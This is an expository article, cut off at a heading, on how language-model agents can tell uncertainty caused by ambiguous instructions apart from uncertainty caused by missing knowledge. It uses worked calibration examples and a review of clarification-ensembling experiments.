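# Knowledge gaps and ambiguous instructions as separate sources of uncertainty in language-model agents

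## Two reasons an agent can be unsure

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions step by step, such as tool calls, clicks or robot skills, to carry out an instruction. An agent can be unsure of its next action for two reasons. It may lack a fact or a skill, and this knowledge uncertainty could be removed by information or training without further input from the user. Or the instruction may leave open what the user wants, which is instruction uncertainty. Researchers disagree on whether an agent that estimates the two separately can predict its own failures better than one that reports a single estimate of its uncertainty. The question is recent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 120 papers in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and found almost no work on agents from before 2024.

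### One instruction, two gaps

Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot to put the cup in the microwave. Two cups are on the counter, one blue and one white, and both are marked microwave-safe. The robot cannot tell which cup the user means, so it gives each a probability of one half. In a second case, the user asks for the blue cup, so the request is clear, but the blue cup has no such mark and its rim looks metallic. The robot gives a probability of one half that the cup is safe to heat.

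The robot's confidence that it should heat the blue cup is 50% in both cases. Entropy doesn't distinguish them either. It measures how spread out a probability distribution is and equals zero when one answer is certain. For both "blue or white" and "safe or unsafe", the entropy is −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit.

The two cases call for different responses, though. Only the user can say which cup they meant, and one short question settles it. Asking which cup they mean doesn't help when the robot is unsure about the unmarked cup. It would do better to look at the base of the cup, find the maker's instructions, or hand the job over to a person. It could also ask the user whether the cup is safe, but Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that users may not have the missing information either. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction. They argue that ambiguity calls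 for clarification, that a missing fact calls for retrieval or deferral, and that a single number combining both isn't enough to choose the right response. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives a shopping example in which an agent may report low confidence because the shop sells many similar shirts, or because the user never gave a size or colour.

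Asking the user every time an agent is unsure has drawbacks. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a long task, each question interrupts a person and stalls the work until the answer comes, and too many questions reduce the user's trust.

The two-cups example simplifies a scene from *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) by Ren, Dixit and colleagues, in which a robot is told to place the bowl in the microwave and finds a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. Ren and colleagues want the robot to ask which bowl. *Introspective Planning* (2024) uses the same scene and calls the request ambiguous, but concludes that the robot should take the plastic bowl because metal does not belong in a microwave. Knowledge can therefore settle an ambiguous instruction, and an agent that lacks it will still see two plausible readings.

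This overlap affects what datasets count as ambiguity. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 pairs of clear and ambiguous kitchen instructions. They label an instruction ambiguous if some step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong choice may do harm. In 42% of the pairs, the choice depends on personal preference, such as a glass or ceramic mug, and they expect a good robot to ask every time. In the other 58%, common sense or safety knowledge should usually settle the choice, such as finding a microwave-safe plate, and they expect the robot to ask sparingly. If an instruction is ambiguous only when the choice depends on the user's preference, as with the mugs, more than half of these "ambiguous" instructions mainly test knowledge.

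### Where the confidence number comes from

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Park et al., 2026) describes an agent as a loop. At each turn, the agent draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on the latest observation and the state of the environment. That state includes a record of everything so far, which the agent can read, and databases that it can see only through its tools. The user or a tool then returns a new observation, and the state changes. The full sequence is called a run, or trajectory. Asking the user a question is one of the possible actions, and the reply is an observation, so uncertainty about the instructions can shrink during a run.

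A planner is the language model, or the part of the agent, that turns an instruction into a sequence of actions. For example, a robot's planner might output "pick up the blue cup" while other software controls the arm movements.

Researchers usually take the planner's confidence from one of three places. One is token probabilities. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole step *y* made of tokens σ₁ to σₖ is the product

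$$p(y)=\prod_{i=1}^{k} p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{i-1}).$$

A description's score is the product of its token probabilities, none of which is greater than one, so a long description of a sensible step can score lower than a short description of a foolish one. Ren and colleagues avoid this by having the model choose among lettered options, so that its decision is a single token. Token probabilities require no extra computation, but Oh and colleagues note that outside users cannot consistently get them from most leading models.

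Measuring agreement among repeated samples requires only the model's outputs. If the planner answers the same prompt ten times and picks the blue cup five times, its confidence in the blue cup is 50%. But taking ten samples at each of twenty steps requires 200 model calls for one task. The method also needs a rule for what counts as agreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Lin and colleagues add that actions are harder to match than sentences, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task.

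The remaining source is verbalised confidence, a number that the model writes out when asked. It works with any model and adds almost no computation, but it has no firm theoretical basis. Oh and colleagues also warn that the numbers tend to inflate as the record of a run grows longer.

In their plain form, all of these signals produce one number per action. An even split between two cups and an even split between "safe" and "unsafe" therefore get the same number, unless the designer asks for two separate estimates or varies the instruction and observes what changes.

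### The older vocabulary

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data or knowledge would remove it, and aleatoric if it would not. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, trace "epistemic" to the Greek for knowledge and "aleatoric" to *alea*, Latin for the rolling of dice. They also show that the boundary between the two is not sharp. A coin toss is the textbook aleatoric event, yet anyone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance.

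Ambiguity is usually classed as aleatoric uncertainty. In the standard treatment, which Lin and colleagues set out, spread that every model shares is aleatoric, and disagreement between models is epistemic. If several models that all fit their training data well are given the request for "the cup", each splits its probability between the blue cup and the white one. More training will not change that, because the request fits both cups. If the same models are asked whether the metallic rim is safe, some assign a high probability to yes and others to no, and more data about cups would reduce the disagreement. Lin and colleagues' taxonomy accordingly lists an instruction with several valid readings as aleatoric.

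Researchers disagree about whether ambiguity in instructions counts as epistemic uncertainty. Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, treat the clarity of a task as part of epistemic uncertainty, along with the robot's familiarity with the task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also call ambiguity epistemic, because asking the user a question can remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues hold that, strictly speaking, it is neither epistemic nor aleatoric. Readers of papers on agents therefore have to check whether "epistemic uncertainty" includes unclear instructions. "Knowledge uncertainty" and "instruction uncertainty" are safer labels because they identify where the missing information lies.

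Instructions can also be ambiguous or underspecified. An ambiguous instruction has several distinct readings, like "the cup" when there are two cups. An underspecified instruction omits a detail that matters to the user. For example, "Book a reasonable flight", from Pu and colleagues, gives no budget. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When* (2026) defines underspecification more narrowly, as a request that states the problem clearly but leaves out facts needed to solve it, such as details of a patient's case. A laboratory test might supply those facts instead of the patient, so this kind of underspecification overlaps with a knowledge gap.

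Some evidence suggests that agents react differently to ambiguous and missing information, but the findings are not all consistent. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks, in their fully specified form and in versions with ambiguous or missing information, for a total of 20,160 runs. Missing information lowered the success rate more than ambiguity did, whether it concerned the goal, the context or the constraints. Pu and colleagues, in a comparison with a single model, found that vague wording could be especially harmful, because phrases like "the file" often led the agent to a confident wrong guess, whereas deleting the information outright sometimes left a gap it could notice. The *AM-Bench* result is more robust because it averages over twenty combinations of model and surrounding software, but it measures success and not whether the agent noticed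 the problem.

### Calibration and ranking

A risk estimate is the agent's stated or computed probability that an action or plan will fail. Confidence is the probability that it will succeed. Confidence is calibrated when it matches observed frequencies, so that 80% of the actions given 80% confidence succeed. Ranking, or discrimination, is how well a score places failures above successes in risk, regardless of its numerical values.

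These are separate merits, as an invented example shows. The robot attempts ten tasks and succeeds at six. Before each attempt, three scoring methods each predict the probability of success.

| Task | Outcome | Constant score | Overconfident score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 2 | success | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 3 | success | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 4 | success | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
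| 5 | failure | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 6 | success | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 7 | success | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 8 | failure | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 9 | failure | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 10 | failure | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| ECE (ten bins) | | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| ROC-AUC | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

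$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{|I_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(I_b)-\mathrm{conf}(I_b)\bigr|.$$

Here *N* is the number of predictions, *I*ᵦ is the set of predictions in bin *b*, and acc and conf are that set's success rate and mean confidence. The constant score puts all ten tasks in one bin, with mean confidence 0.60 and success rate 0.60, so its ECE is zero. It is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish the four tasks that will fail from the rest. The overconfident score also puts all ten tasks in one bin, from 0.9 to 1.0, but its mean confidence is 0.95 and the success rate is 0.60, so its ECE is 0.35. With twenty bins instead of ten, its two values fall into different bins and the ECE rises to 0.39, though the predictions are the same. Lin and colleagues caution that the choice of bins can even reverse the ranking of competing methods.

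ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The overconfident score ranks every pair correctly, so its ROC-AUC is 1.00. The constant score ties on every pair, which gives 0.50, the same as a coin flip. The graded score ranks 12 pairs correctly, ties on 10 and ranks 2 incorrectly, which gives (12 + 5)/24 = 0.71. Oh and colleagues measured lower values, between 0.47 and 0.69, for real agents on retail and telecom tasks.

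The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2 .$$

Lower Brier scores are better. The constant score has a Brier score of (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24. The overconfident score has a worse one, 0.34, even though it ranks the cases perfectly. In Murphy's 1973 decomposition, the Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term fixed by the overall success rate (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). The constant score has no penalty or reward, and the graded score has no penalty and a reward of 0.04. The overconfident score does worst because its penalty of 0.34 exceeds its reward of 0.24, the largest possible.

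The effect of each score on a robot depends on the rule the robot follows. Suppose it hands a task to a person whenever confidence falls below 70%. With the constant score, it hands over all ten tasks. With the overconfident score, it hands over none and fails four. With the graded score, it hands over five, which prevents three of the four failures but interrupts the person needlessly twice.

Overconfidence is easier to fix than poor ranking. Anyone with a record of past outcomes could learn that 0.97 from the overconfident score means "will succeed" and 0.92 means "will fail", and relabel the numbers. Relabelling that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change ROC-AUC, so it can't fix a score that ranks badly. If a new method improves only calibration, relabelling the old score may have worked as well, so a fair study should compare the two.

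Some robot studies know the success rate of each plan over several attempts, and for these Yin and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation. It compares two orderings of *n* items through the differences *d* between their ranks:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Suppose four plans have success rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.96. Only the middle two are out of order, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The correlation is high even though the last plan has a confidence of 96% and fails 80% of the time, because Spearman correlation, like ROC-AUC, does not measure calibration.

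None of these measures records why confidence was low. Suppose the five tasks with a graded score of 0.40 include some unclear requests and some unfamiliar materials. Separate estimates might show that one group fails far more often, which would improve the ranking. They might show that the model's probabilities are too high for unclear requests and about right for the rest, in which case correcting each group separately would improve calibration. Or they might leave every probability unchanged and only affect what the robot does next, so that it asks about task 6 and inspects the cup in task 8. The two cups are an example of this last case, since 50% may be exactly right in both versions.

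A study that separates the two sources of uncertainty needs to establish whether doing so ranks risky cases better, whether it brings stated probabilities closer to observed frequencies, and whether it leads the agent to choose a better response. A positive result on one is not evidence for the others, and few experiments measure all three. Yin and colleagues use Spearman correlation as their formal objective, which measures only ranking. Matsnev computes ROC-AUC, Brier score and ECE for whole runs, and separately counts how often the agent asks for clarification when the task needs it and when it does not.

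## Formal arguments for and against the split

An identity from information theory splits the entropy of a prediction into two parts, which machine-learning researchers usually call aleatoric and epistemic. Researchers accept the algebra but disagree about whether the labels fit the two parts, especially for an agent that can ask questions, and about whether knowing the parts improves a risk estimate.

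### The entropy identity

Suppose several models all fit the same training data. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and let *p*(θ) be the weight each model carries. The combined prediction for an answer *y* is the weighted average

$$p(y)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta).$$

The mutual information between *y* and θ is the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer from learning which model is right:

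$$I(y;\theta)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\sum_y p(y\mid\theta)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{p(y)}.$$

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so this sum breaks in two. In the part with log *p*(*y*), the models average out and leave H[*p*(*y*)], the entropy of the combined prediction. The other part is minus the average entropy of the individual models. Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{H[p(y)]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[p(y\mid\theta)]}_{\text{"aleatoric"}}+\underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{"epistemic"}}.$$

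Here is an invented example with two equally weighted models and two possible answers. The probabilities are for the first answer, "blue" or "safe".

| Question | Model A | Model B | Total (bits) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cup does the user mean? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is the cup safe? (models certain) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is the cup safe? (models fairly sure) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

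The average prediction is 50% in every row, so the total uncertainty is always 1 bit. In the first row, both models give each cup a 50% chance, so all the uncertainty is "aleatoric". In the second, the models give 100% to different cups, so all of it is "epistemic". The third row is a mixture.

A deployed agent normally runs a single model with fixed parameters θ₀. All the weight falls on θ₀, so the combined prediction is that model's own, and the identity becomes H[*p*(*y*|θ₀)] = H[*p*(*y*|θ₀)] + 0. The epistemic term is zero even when the model lacks relevant information. If the robot's only model gives the metallic rim a 50% chance of being safe, the identity attributes the whole bit to chance, although the maker's instructions would settle the question. If the robot runs only model A from the third row, the total drops to 0.47 bits and doesn't include the disagreement with model B. Sampling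 model A ten times doesn't reveal that disagreement, because all ten answers come from the same distribution.

Running several models may not recover the epistemic uncertainty either. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent*, note that this multiplies the cost of training and use. They also cite Kirsch (2025), who found that large models' predictions become less diverse, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty collapses. Several large models may therefore give the same answer without good grounds for it.

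Even with a varied set of models, the two terms are only estimates. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2024) argue that researchers want the aleatoric term to be the entropy that would remain after unlimited data. The expected entropy estimates that quantity from the models' current predictions. They trained very simple models, for which they could calculate everything exactly, on 1 to 1,000 observations. The epistemic term could be far from the reduction in entropy that unlimited data would bring, though the error shrank as the data grew. The third row of the table has the same weakness. It assigns 0.47 bits to chance, but this particular cup is either safe or not, and looking at its base might remove all of the uncertainty.

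### Objections from the agent setting

Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought on what the two terms mean, and show that they conflict even on a toy problem. In that problem, a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one that predicts "yes" with certainty and one that predicts "no" with certainty, as in the second row of the table. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still possible, because only two remain. A third school measures how far the case lies from the training data, so applying its definition would require knowing how many similar cases the learner has seen.

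Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves errors that more data won't remove, though a more flexible model would. Some researchers count those errors as aleatoric because no straight line can avoid them, while others count only errors that no model could avoid.

The second objection is empirical. Kirchhof and colleagues report a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues, who estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a wide range of methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates. The two estimates were also about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, supposedly an epistemic task, and at predicting where human annotators disagree, supposedly an aleatoric one.

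If two scores put every case in the same order, adding the second to the first leaves the ranking, and therefore ROC-AUC, unchanged. But the correlations describe the estimators, and the plotted example uses image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they don't establish that unclear requests and missing knowledge occur together in an agent's work. The two-cups example is constructed so that one occurs without the other. Kirchhof and colleagues anticipate the objection that better estimators might separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and answer that even in a simple linear model the width of a prediction interval doesn't divide into two additive parts.

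Their third objection applies specifically to agents. Before the robot asks which cup the user means, the uncertainty looks irreducible because nothing in the conversation so far can settle the matter, but it also looks reducible because one question would remove it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, writing about engineering models in 2009, concluded that whether an uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric depends on whether the modeller intends to reduce it. On that view, uncertainty about the cup is epistemic while the robot is still prepared to ask, becomes aleatoric when it no longer is, and becomes epistemic again if it thinks of another question.

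Matsnev credits Bickford Smith and colleagues with showing formally that the boundary depends on the modeller. What they derive is more specific. They define uncertainty, *h*, as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best action available under its current beliefs. With squared error as the loss, *h* is the variance, and with a logarithmic loss it is the entropy. The reducible part is then

$$h[p_n]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,h[p_\infty],$$

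where *pₙ* is the prediction after *n* observations, *p*∞ is the prediction after unlimited further data, and π is the policy for collecting those data. The split therefore depends on a loss function, a learning method and a data policy. It is relative to those choices, but it isn't arbitrary, because anyone who makes the same three choices gets the same split.

This definition suits a robot fairly well. If choosing the wrong cup has a loss of 1 and choosing the right cup has a loss of 0, then *h* is a risk estimate: the probability that the robot's best guess is wrong. If the user means the blue cup with probability 0.6, *h* is 0.4. A policy that lets the robot question the user makes all of this risk reducible, but one that lets it read only manuals leaves the risk at 0.4.

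Another difficulty, raised by Lin and colleagues, is that the classical decompositions often assume independent data points drawn from one distribution, but an agent's observations depend on its own earlier actions. Some of its uncertainty also comes from unreliable tools and changing surroundings, which it can't measure by examining its own model. If a search tool fails at random one time in twenty, asking the user or reading a manual won't reveal whether the next call will work.

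### Sorting doubt by who can resolve it

Yin and colleagues' robot-planning paper departs from usual practice by classifying task clarity as epistemic uncertainty, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe two more confusing uses of the terms. In a 2024 method that compares clarified versions of a question, Hou and colleagues call the uncertainty that clarification removes aleatoric, but propose to reduce it by asking the user. Ling and colleagues vary the worked examples in a prompt. They call the uncertainty that persists across sets of examples epistemic and the part that changes with the examples aleatoric, which is close to the reverse of the usual meaning.

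A rule that relies on the name "epistemic uncertainty" can lead an agent to take the wrong action. Suppose a robot looks things up whenever its epistemic uncertainty score is high. If that score also rises when requests are unclear, the robot will search for a manual when it should ask which cup the user means.

A better approach is to separate uncertainty that the user can resolve ("instruction uncertainty") from uncertainty that a source of knowledge can resolve ("knowledge uncertainty"). This avoids having to decide which uncertainty is irreducible in principle. Matsnev's shopping example divides uncertainty similarly.

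Nguyen-Hien and colleagues supply mathematics that fits this definition. They propose to call uncertainty epistemic if some available experiment can reduce it, and they count a user's reply, a retrieved document or a different prompt as experiments. The identity stays the same, but something other than the parameters now varies. For a clarification *C*, the reducible part is

$$I(y;C)=H[p(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{C}\,H[p(y\mid C)].$$

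This removes the single-model problem, because the parameters can stay fixed while the clarification changes. When the robot doesn't know which cup the user means, asking reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0, whether the answer is "the blue one" or "the white one". When the user has asked for the blue cup and the robot is unsure about its rim, hearing "blue" again doesn't reduce the entropy, but reading the manufacturer's instructions reduces it by 1 bit.

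The approach has drawbacks, some of which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge. Designers have to think of each source of uncertainty in advance, and they need real or simulated clarifications to measure it. Ambiguity also comes to depend on the model. A robot that never considers the white cup will calculate that asking would gain it nothing, even though this is when a question would help most.

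The gains from resolving several sources of uncertainty separately don't always sum to the gain from resolving them together, even if the sources are independent given the input. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that this independence is sufficient, but the following case is a counterexample. Suppose a user wants a particular one of two cups heated, exactly one of the cups is microwave-safe, and the robot doesn't know which cup is wanted or which is safe. All four combinations are equally likely. The robot should heat the wanted cup if it is safe and refuse otherwise, so "heat" and "refuse" each have probability one half. Learning only which cup the user wants, or only which cup is safe, doesn't change those probabilities. Each piece of information is therefore worth 0 bits alone, but together they are worth 1 bit. That bit can't be divided into "the user's part" and "the manual's part", although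 the robot needs both pieces of information.

Kirchhof and colleagues object mainly to the aleatoric and epistemic labels, rather than to any separation of uncertainties. They want research on "underspecification uncertainties" as a category of its own, and say that uncertainty about the task needs different treatment from a lack of knowledge. They also accept that the old terms remain useful in training, for example when choosing which data to label next, provided that authors define them.

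### Beliefs in the control layer

Papamarkou and colleagues argue in a position paper that uncertainty should be handled outside the language model, in the control layer, which is the part of an agent system that decides which model, tool or person to consult and when to stop. In their proposal, this layer holds explicit probabilities about things that matter to the task, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected benefit. The language models can remain black boxes whose messages serve as evidence.

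They argue against using token probabilities as those beliefs because a model can assign a very high probability to its next word while the system is still uncertain about the outcome. It can also spread probability over many phrasings of the same answer when there is little uncertainty about the answer itself.

After a message *z* from source *i*, the control layer's belief *r* in outcome *y* becomes

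$$r_t(y)\;\propto\;r_{t-1}(y)\,p_i(z\mid y)^{\alpha_i}.$$

Here *pᵢ*(*z*|*y*) is the probability of that message if *y* is true, which the designer estimates from past tasks, and αᵢ is a weight for the source's reliability. Suppose the kitchen robot starts with a 50% belief that a cup is safe and consults a search tool. On past tasks the tool returned "safe" for 90% of safe cups and 30% of unsafe ones. With α = 1, a "safe" result multiplies the odds by three and raises the belief to 75%. With α = 0.5, the belief rises to only 63%. If the robot repeats the same search and treats the result as fresh evidence at full weight, the belief reaches 90%, although the second search added no new information. Papamarkou and colleagues warn about this kind of correlated evidence and use the weights partly to guard against it.

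An agent should make a further query only if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks. This rule fits the definition that separates the two kinds of uncertainty by who can resolve them, since asking the user and searching the manual are separate queries that differ in both expected benefit and drawbacks. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that exact calculation is often infeasible and suggest looking one step ahead. In the case where the robot needs both the user's choice and the safety information, a robot looking only one step ahead would assign no value to either query and so would make neither.

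Their examples are design patterns, and they present no experiment in which a Bayesian control layer beats an ordinary prompt. They acknowledge that there is limited evidence that agents perform worse without explicit probabilities, and that simple prompting works well on short, low-stakes tasks. They expect the advantage to appear on longer tasks with more tools and higher stakes. They also warn that a model's stated chance of success tends to be too high and needs calibration before the control layer uses it, so the proposal depends on the good calibration it also aims to provide.

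### Equal risk, different remedies

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) observe in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the source of an agent's uncertainty might be irrelevant if the agent is forced to decide.

In case A, the request has two readings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The robot carries out either one successfully with probability 0.9, and acting on the wrong one counts as a failure. It acts on the more likely reading, so its risk of failure is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. If it asks first and gets a clear answer, the risk falls to 1 − 0.9 = 0.10.

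In case B, the request has only one reading, but the task is hard and the robot succeeds 54% of the time. Its risk is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, and asking the user what they meant doesn't change it.

Given a hundred tasks of each kind, a robot that acts without asking will fail about 92 times out of 200. If it states a risk of 46% every time, it is perfectly calibrated without separating the two sources of uncertainty. Separating them can't improve its ranking of tasks by risk either, because the two kinds of task are equally risky. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's remark holds here as long as the robot has to act at once.

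The argument no longer holds when the robot may ask the user a question. Suppose an interruption is as bad for the user as a 5% chance of failure. Asking lowers the chance of failure by 36 percentage points in case A and not at all in case B, so the robot should ask only in A. If it has only the 46% figure, it must treat both cases alike. Over a hundred tasks of each kind, always asking leads to a hundred useless questions, and never asking leads to 36 avoidable failures.

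These figures assume that the user cares which reading the robot picks. If half of all users would be happy with either cup, the risk in case A is only 0.28, and a question removes 0.18 of it. An agent therefore needs to estimate how much the difference matters to the user, as well as how many readings there are.

Separating the two sources can also improve the risk estimate if the single estimate omitted one of them. A planner might report only its confidence in carrying out the reading it chose. In case A it would then state a risk of 10% when the true figure is 46%. Multiplying its confidence by the probability of the reading would correct this, but the planner could get both numbers wrong. If it puts the probability of the likelier reading at 0.8 instead of 0.6, and its chance of carrying that reading out at 0.95 instead of 0.9, the calculated risk is 24%, about half the true value.

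Ranking can also improve when tasks differ in risk. Suppose a robot succeeds on 90% of a hundred clear requests and, without asking, on 54% of a hundred requests like case A. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, it could state 72% confidence for every request. That is calibrated over the whole set, with a Brier score of 0.20 and a ROC-AUC of 0.50. If it detects the ambiguity and states 90% for the clear requests and 54% for the others, the Brier score improves to 0.17 and the ROC-AUC to 0.72. The improvement comes from detecting the ambiguity, since a single confidence score that fell to 54% on the ambiguous requests would have the same Brier score and ROC-AUC.

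## Experiments that rewrite or repeat the question

Question answering is a convenient test of whether a method can separate the two sources of uncertainty, because the questions have known answers and some datasets mark which questions are ambiguous. Most of this work extends or competes with the method in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which keeps the model fixed and changes the question. If clarifying the question changes the answers, the question was ambiguous. If the answers still vary after clarification, the model probably doesn't know the answer.

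### Clarifying before answering

In input clarification ensembling, a language model writes several clarifications of a question, each specifying one interpretation. The model under study then answers every clarified version. Hou and colleagues estimate each set of answer probabilities from ten samples, using a language model to group answers with the same meaning.

Hou and colleagues then apply the entropy identity with clarifications in place of models. They subtract the average entropy of the answers within each clarification from the entropy of the pooled answers. They treat this difference, which measures how much the answers vary between clarifications, as the ambiguity of the question.

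Take "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", an example from Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*. The question could be about teams or players. Suppose a model answers each version ten times, with these invented results:

| Clarified question | New York Yankees | Yogi Berra | Joe DiMaggio | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
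| Which team? | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Which player? | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.72 |
| Pooled | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1.36 |

The average entropy within the two clarifications is (0 + 0.72)/2 = 0.36 bits, so the ambiguity is 1.36 − 0.36 = 1 bit, as expected for an even choice between two readings. The remaining 0.36 bits come from the model's uncertainty about the player. Hou and colleagues suggest letting the user choose from the list of clarifications when the ambiguity is high, and giving the model more knowledge when the remainder is high.

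Hou and colleagues treat the remainder as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They concede that this isn't the usual meaning of the term, and that the estimate holds only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty.

The example gives both readings equal weight. If 95% of users mean the team, the ambiguity is only 0.29 bits, and a model that always answers "the Yankees" picks the wrong reading 5% of the time instead of 50%. The method takes its weights from the clarifying model's output, which may not match how often users mean each reading.

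Hou and colleagues discard a clarification as invalid if every answer to it is some version of "I don't know". This removes readings that the clarifying model made up, but it also removes genuine readings that the answering model has no information about, which are the clearest cases of missing knowledge.

### How well the method finds ambiguous questions

Hou and colleagues tested the ambiguity score on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of naturally occurring factual questions that marks the ambiguous ones and lists their readings. GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. The score ranked ambiguous questions above clear ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.72. Asking GPT-3.5 how likely the question was to be ambiguous gave 0.55, as did semantic entropy, the entropy of repeated answers to the original question after grouping them by meaning.

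Hou and colleagues also built a dataset, AmbigInst, with 15 ambiguous and 10 clear instructions, each paired with around 15 inputs. One ambiguous instruction is to sort objects in ascending order, with no property specified. The method scored 0.81 on AmbigInst, against 0.66 for semantic entropy. However, AmbigInst is an easier test because they generated the ambiguous instructions with ChatGPT, made the ambiguities explicit, and removed any input whose answer stayed the same under every reading.

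The comparison on AmbigQA favoured their method in two ways. It used GPT-4, while the rival scores used the weaker GPT-3.5, and for each question GPT-4 was given the 16 most similar questions as worked examples. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, repeated the test using GPT-4 for every method. They used three fixed worked examples, three clarifications per question and five answers per clarification. Walha and colleagues also repeated it, with GPT-4o writing the clarifications for two newer models. The table gives ROC-AUC on AmbigQA. The last column gives each study's best result from scores that group or count repeated answers without separating the sources of uncertainty.

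| Test | Answering model | Clarification ensembling | Best single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Walha and colleagues | Phi-4 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Walha and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

With 200 questions, half of them ambiguous, the standard error of a ROC-AUC near 0.65 is about 0.04, so small differences in the table could be chance. The method beat the single scores in three of the four tests. When every method used GPT-4, counting how often the model repeated its first answer worked just as well. Lee and colleagues got between 0.62 and 0.65 for clarification ensembling with newer GPT and Gemini models, so using better models to answer the questions hasn't restored the original result.

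The clarifications seem to be the weak point. When Hou and colleagues replaced GPT-4's clarifications with the readings listed in the dataset, ROC-AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.90. They also quote a warning from the AmbigQA paper that many of the dataset's ambiguities become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages. For example, one question is about the lowest number on the FM dial, and recognizing its ambiguity requires knowing that the answer depends on the country.

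Finding an ambiguity therefore takes knowledge, and the model that writes the clarifications has knowledge gaps, so it can miss a reading, like the robot that never considers the white cup. If it offers only the team reading of the World Series question, a user who meant the player gets a wrong answer with no warning. The dataset contains only the readings its annotators found, and nobody asked the people who wrote the questions what they had meant. These experiments can show that a score matches annotators' judgments about which questions are ambiguous, but not that it accounts for what a particular user meant.

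Missing knowledge can also be mistaken for ambiguity. Suppose a question is clear and the model is equally likely to give either of two answers. The clarifying model writes three rewordings with the same meaning, and the model answers each five times. By chance, the answers to one rewording may split 4–1 and those to another 2–3, and the method counts the difference as disagreement between readings. On average, it reports about 0.12 bits of ambiguity where there is none. More samples reduce this error, which doesn't occur when the model has the knowledge to answer correctly every time.

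### Similar answers and ambiguous phrases

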